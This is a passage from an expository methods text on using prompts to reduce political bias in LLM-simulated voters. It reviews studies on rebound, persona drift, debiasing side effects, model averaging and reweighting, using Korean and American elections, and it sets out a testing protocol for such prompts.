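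### Whether "not as an AI" can backfire

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Similarly, a prompt that says "not as an AI" might make the model answer more like an AI assistant, since it has to process those words to follow them.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models with prompts that named a topic and told the model not to mention a particular word. They added filler text of different kinds and lengths and measured the probability of the forbidden word. The instruction often made the word more likely, an effect known as ironic rebound. The rebound was strongest when the filler was about the same topic and weakest when the filler repeated what came before. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

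Part of this effect may come from mentioning the forbidden word rather than from the word "not", because language models tend to reuse words that have just appeared. The main baseline was the forbidden word's probability after a very long stretch of filler. A fairer comparison would mention the word without forbidding it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made this kind of comparison inside the models by training simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never raised, even when the model avoided writing about it. But in the later stages of processing, the signal was generally weaker than when the prompt mentioned the concept openly. Forbidding a concept therefore seems to leave a trace of it, but not one that is consistently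 stronger than the trace left by an ordinary mention.

Both studies used fairly small models and tested words or concepts, not political viewpoints, so they don't show that "not as an AI" makes a simulated voter more like an assistant. The phrase names no party or candidate, so it is probably less risky than an instruction such as "do not favour the progressive candidate", which names the unwanted choice. "Answer as this voter would" makes the same request as Kang's sentence without mentioning an AI, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

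## Errors that the prompts leave in place

Kang's full prompt removed most of the average error in the Korean simulations. The remaining errors differ in direction by model and election, and some of the largest favour neither side, so they are not just a weaker version of the original progressive lean.

### Opposite errors from the same prompt

With the same prompt, Qwen3 and EXAONE overestimated opposing candidates in the 2025 presidential election. Qwen3 put the progressive, Lee Jae-myung, at 61.3 percent of the vote, 11.8 points too high, and EXAONE put the conservative, Kim Moon-soo, at 58.4 percent, 17.2 points too high.

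The ballot accounts for part of both errors. It listed only Lee and Kim, although other candidates won 9.4 percent of the real vote, so their combined simulated share had to be too high. Among real voters who chose one of the two, Lee won 54.5 percent. Measured against that split, the errors are smaller but still in opposite directions, with Qwen3 overstating Lee by 6.8 points and EXAONE overstating Kim by 12.9.

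Adding a sentence that moves both models by the same amount cannot correct both, because their estimates of Lee's share are 19.7 points apart. At best, one model would end up almost ten points too progressive and the other almost ten points too conservative. A sentence can affect two models differently, but there is no reason to expect the difference to reduce these errors. In this election, the full prompt moved Qwen3's moderates slightly towards Lee and EXAONE's moderates a long way away from him.

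Writing a separate prompt for each model would work only if each model's error stayed the same from one election to the next. Qwen3's error changed direction under the full prompt: it understated the progressive party by 4.3 points in 2020 and 3.5 points in 2024, then overstated Lee in 2025. Kang also simulated the June 2022 local elections for 17 mayors and governors. In Qwen3's simulation, the Democratic Party won 12 of these races, but it actually won 5. EXAONE's simulation also gave the party 5 wins, and it named the right party in 15 of the 17 races.

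### Differences between groups shrink

A simulation can get the national total right while making its voters too similar. In the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, Kang's four models on average underestimated the winning party by 29 to 32 points in South Jeolla, a progressive stronghold, and by 25 to 28 points in Daegu, a conservative one. They slightly overestimated the winner in closer regions.

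Kang argues that this flattening makes the national result look too conservative because Gyeongsang, the conservative region around Daegu, has more voters than Jeolla. But if conservative votes are missing from the larger region, the national total should come out too progressive. Something else must explain why Qwen3 leaned slightly conservative in those two elections.

Some of the flattening of regional differences occurs before the model receives the prompt. In the Korean General Social Survey, 56 percent of people in Jeolla are progressive and 28 percent are moderate. If partisans vote by their labels and moderates split evenly, the progressive share of the vote there is 70 percent (56 + 14). With the larger moderate group that Kang took from Gallup's figures, it is 61 percent. The balanced moderate description then gives a moderate in Jeolla the same voting history as a moderate in Daegu.

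The simulations shrink the gap between young men and young women even more. In the 2022 exit poll, support for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age. In the two best simulations, the gap was 6.0 to 6.8 points. The 2025 simulations also reproduced the direction of the gender gap but not its size. In that year's exit poll, 37.2 percent of men in their twenties and 10.3 percent of women of the same age chose Lee Jun-seok, the candidate of a new conservative party.

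Correlation, a common measure of accuracy, does not detect this failure. Across groups defined by age and sex, the simulated and real shares for 2022 had a correlation of 0.92 with Qwen3 and 0.93 with EXAONE. But correlation does not depend on scale. If three groups really vote 60, 50 and 40 percent conservative and a simulation gives 52, 50 and 48, the correlation is 1 even though the simulation has removed four fifths of the difference between the groups.

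The same kind of simulation exaggerates partisanship and understates gaps between regions and sexes, probably because the model closely follows the persona's political description, which takes several sentences, and makes little use of sex and province, which take a word each. Kang didn't test this, but a researcher could by adding a sentence about what living in Jeolla or being a young man tends to mean politically, though that would risk introducing another caricature.

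### A third candidate who vanishes

In 2017 the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4 percent of the vote, but he received 0.9 percent in Qwen3's simulation. The two leading candidates together took almost 99 percent of the simulated vote, compared with 65 percent in reality.

Kang suggests two causes. The first is that models learn from text written after the election, which treats the losers as marginal. The second is that an electorate made up of progressives, moderates and conservatives fits a contest between two camps and has no obvious supporters for a third.

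Kang searched for Ahn's name in the agents' written reasons. With Qwen3, 10.6 percent of agents mentioned him, but only 7.4 percent of those voted for him. With EXAONE, 0.7 percent mentioned him, and 97 percent of those voted for him. Kang concludes that the Qwen3 agents consider Ahn and reject him, while the EXAONE agents fail to consider him.

The conclusion about Qwen3 is reasonable, but the one about EXAONE is weaker. Ahn's name was on the list of candidates in the prompt, so it was part of the model's input. Agents also had only two or three sentences to justify their vote, and people who explain a choice briefly tend to name what they chose. If EXAONE's agents named only their own candidate, the numbers would be the same whether or not the other candidates had affected the vote.

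Kang then rewrote the scenario for Qwen3. The new version listed Ahn first, described his pledges in as much detail as those of the two leaders, and presented the election as a three-way race. It used only information that was public before election day.

| Candidate | Real share | Original scenario | Rewritten scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Jae-in | 41.1 | 71.2 | 52.7 |
| Hong Joon-pyo | 24.0 | 27.4 | 26.3 |
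| Ahn Cheol-soo | 21.4 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Yoo Seung-min | 6.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Sim Sang-jung | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Ahn's share rose to 18.8 percent, with most of the gain coming from Moon. Kang reports that the mean absolute error fell from 13.3 points to 5.1, although the shares in the table give 5.4. Either way, the improvement is larger than most debiasing sentences could be expected to produce, and it came from describing the election differently while keeping the voters the same.

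It is unclear whether the rewritten scenario counts as a correction. The original gave Ahn less detail than his rivals, and a candidate with a fifth of the vote deserves a full description. But Kang already knew how many votes Ahn had won, and rewrote the scenario because the first result was wrong. The rewrite also changed three things at once, including moving Ahn to the top of the list, which can attract votes by itself. Yoo, who won 6.8 percent in the real election, went from almost no simulated votes to none.

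Lee Jun-seok won 8.3 percent of the vote in the 2025 election, but when Kang added him to the ballot, Llama-3.1-8B gave him 13.8 percent, EXAONE 25.0 and DeepSeek-R1-8B 31.8. A general rule of giving third candidates more prominence would have made these errors worse. A researcher who knew the result of only one election would have adopted that rule if it was 2017 and the opposite rule if it was 2025.

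Adding a third name also changed the apparent political lean. With two candidates, DeepSeek gave Lee Jae-myung 63.7 percent, about 14 points too much. With three, it gave him 33.2 percent, about 16 points too little, and Kim won. The rewrite for 2017 is therefore best understood as tuning to a known result. It shows that the scenario strongly influences the results. It would become a correction only if Kang turned it into a rule, such as giving each candidate space in proportion to early polls and shuffling the order, and the rule worked on elections it was not written for.

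### Drift in conversation

Kang's agents vote once and never interact. Researchers who study campaigns or persuasion have agents talk to each other, and agents may not maintain their personas over a whole conversation even if they do so for a single answer.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all long since replaced. A third agent, the default agent, had only the instruction "You are an American". After each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

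The default agent's ratings hardly changed, while the partisans' ratings drifted towards them. On three of the topics the default agent was close to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it favoured neither side, and the partisans converged between their starting positions.

The partisans drifted the same way when the default agent was absent, so its skill at arguing can't alone explain the drift. Two Republican agents who debated each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded groups of British voters became more polarised in a comparable experiment.

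Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default position of one of the open models, Mistral, by training it on answers written by a Republican persona. When they repeated the debates with the original personas, the agents drifted towards the new, more Republican default. Since only the model had changed, this is good evidence that its default position causes the drift.

Reminding agents who they are doesn't seem to be enough to prevent drift, since each agent received its full backstory again before every reply and still drifted. The earlier formula splits an answer between the model's picture of a group and its default opinion, and the weight on the default appears to grow as the conversation goes on.

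Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found a similar but less consistent pattern with five somewhat newer models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. Republican agents generally moved towards the neutral agent, which had no party, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly kept their starting positions. The neutral agents were usually closer to the Democrats.

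Llama's neutral agent was an exception on abortion, where it took a middle position. Neutral agents also stayed near the centre throughout the tests in which agents had a stated gender. Like-minded agents did sometimes become more extreme, which Taubenfeld and colleagues had not seen. This happened only when a neutral agent joined two Republicans discussing illegal immigration, or two Democrats discussing gun violence or abortion.

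Some of the movement may also come from the method. A separate language model scored each statement from 1 to 7, and it could have scored a polite concession as a change of mind. The climate debate was about whether a city should allow a factory that would create jobs but destroy local habitats. Agents from both parties opposed the factory, so the debate was a weak test of partisanship.

### Unequal responses to the same push

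Party-alignment cues push conservative and progressive agents in opposite directions. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that these pushes cancel out in the total, as they might if they had equal force.

Four open models answered the Political Compass Test as 200,000 different personas. The test uses 62 statements to place people on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The study then added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona and measured the average change. In the table, a plus sign means a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

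| Model | Economic axis, right label | Economic axis, left label | Social axis, right label | Social axis, left label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +1.18 | −2.18 | +2.26 | −1.57 |
| Llama | +2.19 | +0.16 | +3.20 | +0.68 |
| Qwen | +2.29 | −0.15 | +2.44 | +0.47 |
| Zephyr | +1.60 | −1.99 | +1.13 | −1.27 |

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that models move further right than left, perhaps because they start on the left. That fits Llama and Qwen, but Mistral and Zephyr moved further left than right on the economic axis. Starting on the left also can't explain why Llama and Qwen became slightly more authoritarian when given the label "libertarian".

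If half of the personas had the right-wing label and half had the left-wing one, the average economic position would move 1.2 points to the right with Llama and 1.1 with Qwen, but 0.5 points to the left with Mistral. A symmetrical prompt can therefore introduce a political bias, in a direction that depends on the model. These are small, old models and the labels are blunter than a party name, so the sizes of these shifts won't carry over to a current election simulation, but it would still need to check both sides separately.

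Language adds another complication. In *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic, the models wrote passages in favour, passages against and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two kinds.

The answer depended far more on the language than on the model. Of the systematic variation, 62 percent involved language, 26 percent came from the topic alone and 12 percent involved the model. Almost all of the language effect varied by topic, so a language that shifted the neutral passages one way on gender might shift them the other way on democracy. A fixed correction for each language, such as adding two points for every prompt in Korean, would therefore not work.

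However, the systematic variation was only 12 percent of the total. The other 88 percent was variation among passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, in response to ten prompts that differed in wording, genre and the aspect of the topic they asked about. The spread was the same when the researchers removed randomness from the models' word choice, so the differences among the prompts caused it.

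Amayuelas and colleagues measured the models' own neutral writing, not the votes of personas. They also gave all the models the same translations, so an odd phrase in one language could look like an effect of the language. Still, a debiasing prompt that works in English on taxes needs new tests in Korean and on immigration. Kang tested only Korean prompts and did not compare them with prompts in other languages.

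### Debiasing prompts for other kinds of bias

Researchers have tested debiasing prompts more often on gender and race than on politics, and the results are similarly uneven. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which worker the pronoun referred to. They measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", and averaged the size of this gap over 40 occupations. With no debiasing, Llama 3 8B's gap was 27.8 points. Several prompts changed it:

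- an instruction to avoid bias reduced it to 25.8;
- two methods that had the model reconsider its answer for stereotypes raised it to 29.0 and 29.6;
- a method that first replaced the telling words with neutral placeholders reduced it to 5.7;
- a false statement of the opposite stereotype, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, reduced it to 9.3.

The placeholder method, which otherwise looks like the clear winner, left most of the old associations in place in three of the four models. Sivakumar and colleagues compared each model's pattern of bias across occupations before and after debiasing. With placeholders, the correlation between the two patterns fell to 0.69 for Llama 3 8B but stayed at 0.88 or higher for the other three models.

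Stating the opposite stereotype could cause a different problem, overcorrection. When the statement was about "all" workers instead of "most", the correlation became negative in three of the four models. These models now tended to link women with occupations they had linked with men. In the fourth model, Falcon, the same statement left the old pattern largely in place. EXAONE's swing from progressive to conservative in 2025 was a similar overcorrection.

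A prompt can also reduce one bias and increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession in ten small models. They targeted one type at a time and checked all four after each attempt. They tested a debiasing prompt and three methods that change a model's internal activity or its weights. Across all four methods, a score that combines fairness with coherence improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6 percent of cases. The score for untargeted biases got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of checks.

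The prompt alone lowered the targeted stereotype score in 45 percent of runs, about what chance would produce. But this was a hard test for a prompt, because most of the ten models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The side effects are a more useful warning, because anyone who checks only the party totals after changing a prompt could miss new errors for women, older voters or a particular region. In a political example, the American study doubled one group's error by adding an instruction to be fair.

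### Averaging several models

Averaging Qwen3 and EXAONE may offset their biases if they lean in opposite directions. For 2025, the average gives Lee 51.5 percent and Kim 48.6 percent. Kang describes this as within 2.1 points of the real result, but that is true only of Lee's share. Kim's is still 7.4 points too high, partly because the ballot left out the other candidates.

Over five elections, the average of all four models had an MAE of 6.1 points and predicted four winners correctly. Qwen3, the best single model on average, had an MAE of 6.5 points and predicted three. Averaging also avoids the need to know in advance which model will do best.

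It works only when models make different mistakes, and usually they don't. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured this by asking how many random people it would take to match a model's accuracy:

r = V / G.

G is the model's average squared error and V is the variance of one person's answer, both summed over the possible answers. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that is typically ten percentage points off on both answers has a G of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so it is as accurate as a random sample of 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people.

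Sixteen models estimated the answers to 961 survey questions, mostly by predicting the percentages directly rather than playing individual voters. Each model was as accurate as a survey of between 6 and 23 people. If their errors had been unrelated, the models together would have been as accurate as a survey of 207 people, but the best combination only matched a survey of 25. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

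The opposite errors in the 2025 Korean election therefore look like an exception. If two equally good models have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies precision (the inverse of error variance) by 2 / (1 + ρ). When ρ is 0.8, precision rises by only 11 percent. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since they may share a lean.

### Reweighting the agents

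Kang also tried changing how much each agent's vote counts. The weight of agent i is

wᵢ ∝ exp(β[model, orientation] + β[orientation, province]).

The first β corrects for a model that, for example, makes progressives too influential, and the second corrects for a province where the simulation has too many progressives. If an agent's two values add up to −0.2, its vote counts e^−0.2, or about 0.82, times as much as the vote of an agent whose values add up to zero. Kang chose the values that best reproduced past results, with a penalty for large ones. The weights don't depend on candidates' names, so they can apply to a new election.

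Kang tested the method by predicting each of the five elections with weights fitted on the other four. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Election predicted | Plain average of four models | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| 2020 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Average | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Correct winners | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

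The method reduced the average error slightly but predicted one fewer winner correctly. It made the prediction for 2024 much worse, although the plain average had been almost perfect that year. It didn't improve the prediction for 2017, because no set of weights can recover the support of a candidate for whom hardly any agents voted.

The 2022 local elections were a stricter test because Kang had not used them at all in the fitting. Reweighting reduced the error from 2.29 points to 1.57, but both methods predicted the right party in only 12 of the 17 races and got the overall winner wrong. EXAONE alone had an error of 0.54 points.

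The weights also may not capture any real pattern. For the 2020 election, where the gain was largest, Kang shuffled the results of the other elections and refitted the weights 100 times. The error was 2.36 points with the true results and averaged 2.80 with the shuffled ones, and the true-result error fell near the middle of the shuffled range. If shuffled results work about as well as true ones, the gain probably owes little to patterns in past elections. Five elections are very few for a formula with 63 adjustable values, even though the penalty makes it behave as if it had about seven.

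A simpler adjustment is to weight the agents by the turnout of their age group. Almost all of Kang's agents vote, while about two thirds of eligible voters took part in the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, and older people voted at higher rates. The weighting reduced the error in five of eight runs, each time by less than a point.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also alter its internal activations. Tam removed the partisan direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it generated text. This weakened the partisan content, but some of the text still leaned to one side.

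### Supplying real answers

Adding real survey results to the prompt helped far more than adding models. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from weekly American polls conducted after the models' training ended. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions alone were as informative as polling 31 people. Combining it with 12 other models raised that number to 33. Showing it the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised the number to 39, and showing it half of the poll raised it to about 50.

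The gain was larger for groups such as women or Republicans. Without help, the model's estimates for a group were worth 27 members of that group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, they were worth 163. Much of this comes from simple arithmetic, which a researcher can also do without the prompt:

corrected group share = real overall share + (simulated group share − simulated overall share).

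Suppose a model estimates support for a candidate at 60 percent overall and 45 percent among young men, and the real overall figure is 52 percent. The corrected figure for young men is 52 + (45 − 60) = 37 percent. If the model overstates support by eight points in every group, this correction removes the error completely. For Claude Fable 5.2, the correction alone raised the worth of a group estimate from 27 to 116.

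The correction does not restore differences between groups that the simulation has shrunk. If a simulation shows a gap of 6 points between young men and young women when the real gap is 25, the corrected gap is still 6 points. A lean that affects only Republicans also remains, because the calculation removes only the error that a group shares with everyone else. Bang and colleagues measured the size of errors in general, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing political bias.

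Adding information to the prompt helps much only when it is closely related to the question. Recent results from other pollsters barely improved the estimates. An earlier poll with the same question helped a great deal, but that poll on its own was already as informative as surveying 286 people. Claude Fable 5.2 raised that number to 390 when given the earlier result in its prompt, while the gains from other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

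An election's overall result isn't available before the vote, so for a forecast Onami and colleagues use the previous election instead. They show their simulated voters the last national vote shares and scale the voters' habitual party loyalties to match. This ties the simulation to real data, but it also pulls the forecast towards the last result, even when voters have since changed their minds.

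## How to test whether a prompt reduces the lean

A prompt can bring simulated totals closer to the real ones by correcting the model's idea of how people vote. It can also do so by pushing every answer a lucky distance, or by making the answers more random. Telling these apart takes a test planned in advance, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the population and the real figures to compare it with before writing the prompt.
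2. Measure the error for each group, with its sign, as well as the MAE.
3. Run the same agents under the old prompt and the new one.
4. Change one part of the prompt at a time.
5. Repeat the test on other models.
6. Confirm the result on elections that played no part in writing the prompt.

### Setting the target first

The target comes first because simulations leave many choices open. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated a test from Argyle and colleagues' original work on silicon sampling. The test measures whether links between survey answers, such as church attendance and vote, are as strong among simulated people as among real ones. Cummins tried 66 set-ups with different models, randomness settings, prompt layouts and amounts of personal information. In the 53 that produced enough usable answers, the correlation between the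 simulated and real patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study.

A researcher could defend any of these set-ups, so someone who tries several and reports the best one can make a poor method look good. Cummins therefore advises researchers to write down the purpose of the simulation, the human benchmark and the criterion for success before generating any answers, and ideally to publish that plan. For a debiasing prompt, the plan also has to define who counts as a moderate, because the right target for moderates depends on that definition.

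Benchmarks contain errors too. Kang compares the simulated votes of each age group and sex with exit polls of about 80,000 voters, which have a stated margin of error of 0.8 points. In 2025 the exit poll overestimated Lee Jae-myung's national share by about 2.3 points, so a simulation that matched it would have had a small progressive lean. Official results don't have this problem, but they are broken down only by where people voted, not by age or ideology.

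The signed error for each group shows which groups the simulation gets wrong, much as the signed desirability gap did for survey questions. It is also useful to fit a line through the groups' real and simulated shares, with real shares on the horizontal axis. A slope of 1 means the differences between groups are the right size, and a lower slope means the simulation has shrunk them. In the earlier example, the simulation removed four fifths of the difference between groups, so the slope is only 0.2 even though the correlation is perfect.

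The plan should also name a simple method that the simulation has to beat. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out that most silicon sampling studies don't compare their results with those of ordinary statistical models trained on survey data. For elections, the obvious comparison is a poll. Kang reports that the final polls missed by an average of 1.9 points in both the 2017 and the 2022 presidential elections, while Qwen3 with the full prompt missed by 13.3 points in 2017 and 2.1 in 2022.

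### The same agents under both prompts

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 moderate agents under a bare prompt and then again under a debiasing prompt. The numbers below are invented, but they give the same two rates as Kang's averages.

| | Progressive under new prompt | Conservative under new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive under old prompt | 560 | 260 | 820 |
| Conservative under old prompt | 30 | 150 | 180 |
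| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The moderate-to-progressive rate falls from 82 to 59 percent. The 710 agents who vote the same way both times don't affect the change, which depends only on the 260 who switch to the conservative and the 30 who switch to the progressive. If b and c are those two numbers and n is the number of agents, then

change = (b − c) / n = 230 / 1,000 = 23 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(290 − 52.9) / 1,000 ≈ 1.54 points.

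The 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 20 to 26 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 agents would give a slightly wider interval, about 19 to 27. The bigger advantage of using the same agents is that the two electorates can't differ by chance. The researcher can also check what the 30 agents who moved against the trend have in common.

Some agents will switch their vote even when they get the same prompt twice, because Kang's models pick their words with some randomness. Running the old prompt a second time shows how often this happens. If about 30 agents switch in each direction between the two identical runs, the 30 in the table are probably noise.

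Kang used the same random seed for every simulation, so the agents were probably the same under both prompts. If Kang kept the individual votes, a table like this one would need no new runs.

### Reduced or removed

Suppose good evidence shows that 54 percent of real moderates voted progressive. The error then fell from 28 points under the old prompt to 5 under the new one, so the new prompt clearly reduced the lean.

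An ordinary significance test can't show that a prompt has removed the lean, because it can miss a real error when there are too few agents. With 100 agents and a rate of 62 percent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 52 to 72 percent, which includes the benchmark of 54 percent even though the best estimate is eight points too high.

An equivalence test avoids this by requiring the researcher to show that the error is small. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, say 3 points, and declares success only if the whole 90 percent interval for the error lies between −3 and +3. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.) In the example, the interval is 5 ± 2.6, or 2.4 to 7.6, so the prompt fails. The result shows that the prompt reduced the lean, but not that it eliminated it.

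With 1,000 agents, the simulated rate must be within about 0.4 points of the benchmark to pass. With 5,000, it could be up to 1.8 points away. These figures treat the 54 percent benchmark as exact. If it came from a poll of 1,000 moderates, the interval with 1,000 agents would widen to about 3.7 points either way, and no result could pass. The researcher would then need a larger poll or a wider margin.

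The right margin depends on the purpose. Moderates make up 48 percent of Kang's electorate, so a 3-point error among them moves a candidate's national share by about 1.4 points and the gap between two candidates by almost 3. That may be acceptable for studying broad trends, but it is too large for predicting the winner of a race as close as the 2022 presidential election, which was decided by 0.73 points.

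Reporting only the size of the change can make overcorrection look like success. If the new prompt had lowered the rate to 31 percent, the change would have been 51 points, more than twice the actual change, but the error would have been −23, a strong conservative lean.

The test should include elections in which moderates voted differently, to check whether the simulated rate rises and falls with the real one. A prompt that always produces 54 percent would also pass in this election, but it would fail once the real rate changed.

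### Why more agents do not replace more elections

The interval of 20 to 26 points covers only random variation in which agents the researcher drew and how they answered. It does not measure how the prompt would perform in another election or on another model. The intervals Kang reports have the same limit. Qwen3's 95 percent interval for Lee Jae-myung's 2025 vote share was 59.9 to 62.7 percent, but Lee won 49.4 percent.

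*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40 percent of people would answer yes to a question but 60 percent of simulated respondents do. With six simulated answers or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. Adding more answers narrows the interval around 60 percent, and from about 18 answers onwards it excludes the true value of 40 percent.

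One method chooses the number of simulated answers by calibrating on similar questions that have human results. It builds an interval from the first k simulated answers to each question, then picks the largest k for which the intervals still contain the human results often enough. For 95 percent intervals, it allows misses on only 2.5 percent of the calibration questions, half the usual 5 percent, because the human results also come from samples and sampling error can hide about half of the misses.

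The uncertainty in a prompt's average effect has several sources. If a researcher tests it on E elections and M models with N agents in each run, then roughly

variance of the average effect = (variance between elections) / E + (variance between models) / M + (variance between agents) / (E × M × N).

Only the last term shrinks when N grows, and in Kang's study it is tiny. The change in the moderate-to-progressive rate averaged −23 points over the ten runs, but individual runs ranged from −64 to +42. If the runs count as ten independent results, the 95 percent interval for the average is −48 to +2 points. The 23-point fall therefore describes these ten runs precisely but is a very uncertain prediction for a new election.

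This comparison slightly understates how much the prompt helped, because the 42-point rise corrected a conservative lean. Measuring the distance from an even split avoids this problem. That distance shrank by 22 points on average, with an interval of about 7 to 38. This interval is too narrow, because the ten runs share five elections and two models.

Local elections offer more races, but these are not independent either. The 17 Korean races of June 2022 took place on the same day and in the same national mood, so they provide far less evidence than 17 separate elections would.

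Results also vary between versions of the same model. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 American presidential election in seven swing states and predicted the right winner in six. Its results became stable at about 300 agents per state, but the April and September 2024 versions of Alibaba's Qwen-Max disagreed about Georgia. Given the same neutral description of the candidates, the older version put the Republicans 10 points ahead and the newer one put the Democrats 16 points ahead. The newer version still had the Democrats 8 points ahead when the text favoured Donald Trump. The main forecast used the older version, a choice Zhou and colleagues call "fortuitous".

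### Sixteen prompts

Kang tested the four parts of the debiasing prompt only as a bundle. A further experiment could switch each part on or off independently, which gives 16 prompts. All 16 should state the agent's political orientation, include the same belief labels and election context, and ask for a reason before the vote. Otherwise the comparison would again mix the effect of the debiasing text with the effect of basic information that the bare prompt left out.

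It would be cheaper to start with the full prompt and remove one part at a time, but this can be misleading when two parts do the same job. Take an invented case with only two parts, where each cell shows the signed error in points:

| | No balanced description | Balanced description |
|---|---|---|
| No persona-perspective instruction | +28 | +8 |
| Persona-perspective instruction | +10 | +5 |

Removing the balanced description from the full prompt raises the error from 5 to 10, and removing the persona-perspective instruction raises it from 5 to 8. Removing both raises it to 28, far more than the 13 a researcher might expect from adding the two increases. Each part works well alone but adds little when the other is present. Both therefore look minor when removed one at a time, and only a design that tests every combination shows their effect.

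To estimate the effect of one part, the researcher subtracts the average result of the eight prompts without it from the average of the eight with it, so each estimate uses all 16 runs. The design can also estimate how pairs and larger groups of parts work together, for a total of 15 effects. If none of the parts did anything and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be 54 percent, so the plan should name the few effects that matter most, probably those of the four single parts.

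The prompts for moderates contain no party-alignment cues, so any change in moderates' votes when the researcher switches the cues on must be noise. Likewise, the balanced description shouldn't affect partisans. Each agent therefore receives eight different prompts, twice each, and the repeats show how much its vote varies by chance.

Testing many prompts is affordable. A run of 5,000 agents costs about $0.25, so testing 16 prompts costs about $4 per model and election, or $40 for two models and five elections. Kang puts the price of a single professional telephone poll at about $50,000.

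### Controls

Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answers, even if the text has nothing to do with politics. In Wali and Tayyab's simulations, articles about pasta and chess made some partisan personas less hostile. To check for this effect, a placebo prompt replaces the debiasing sentence with a non-political one of equal length, such as a description of the voter's journey to work. If the placebo reduces the lean as much as the debiasing sentence does, the content of the debiasing sentence isn't the cause.

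Swapping party labels shows how strongly a cue works on each side. The researcher swaps the candidates' biographies and policies between the conservative and progressive parties, then counts how many partisan agents stay with their party. Real voters care about both party and policy, so the correct number can't be known without human data. But if progressives follow the label almost every time and conservatives only half the time, the cues are affecting the two groups unequally.

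Researchers can use mirrored descriptions to test for a lean in the wording itself. Kang describes moderates as having voted for both progressive and conservative candidates. Swapping "progressive" and "conservative" in that sentence shouldn't change the results. Researchers can also write the partisan descriptions as exact opposites, sentence by sentence. Real conservatives and progressives are not mirror images, so these descriptions are only for finding faults in the prompt, and the final simulation should still use accurate ones.

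The order in which a prompt lists the candidates can substantially change an agent's answer. Zhou and colleagues asked each agent for its probability of voting for each candidate and changed only the order of the names in the answer template. One agent, a Protestant woman aged 75 or over in Pennsylvania, gave Kamala Harris 50 percent and Trump 30 percent when Trump's name came first. When Harris's name came first, the two numbers swapped. Another agent's probability of voting for Harris fell from 70 percent to 30 percent, and all 40 points went to other candidates or not voting. The paper describes three such "swing agents", which shows that these shifts happen but not how common they are.

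Randomising the candidate order requires no extra runs. With two candidates, half of the agents can see one order and half the other, as long as each agent keeps its order under all 16 prompts. With five, it is enough to rotate the list so that each name appears equally often in each position.

Models may also have learned who won a real election from reports in their training text. Using invented candidates rules this out. If two fictional candidates with equally attractive platforms run for the real parties, a large gap in support among moderates points to the party names or the prompt. Such a race has no real result, so the test can detect a lean but can't measure accuracy.

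Adding one prompt each for the placebo, the swapped labels, the mirrored descriptions and the invented candidates brings the total to 20 prompts and the cost to $50.

A prompt can also correct the average answer by making the simulated voters too alike. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which the average simulated answers matched those of real people but varied much less. Nearly half of the regression coefficients, which measure how answers change with traits such as age, differed significantly from the human ones, and in a third of cases the sign was wrong.

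In a vote between two candidates, the overall share can't show this loss of variety, because a candidate can get 59 percent whether the supporters are spread across all groups or concentrated in a few. The researcher has to look at small groups, such as young moderate women in Seoul, and count how many vote unanimously, which real groups of that kind rarely do.

### How much depends on the wording

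A debiasing sentence can be worded in many ways, and another wording might work better or worse. Zhou and colleagues gave simulated voters in Pennsylvania eight versions of the background text about the candidates. Democratic support ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent depending on the version, a difference as large as the average effect of Kang's prompt on moderates.

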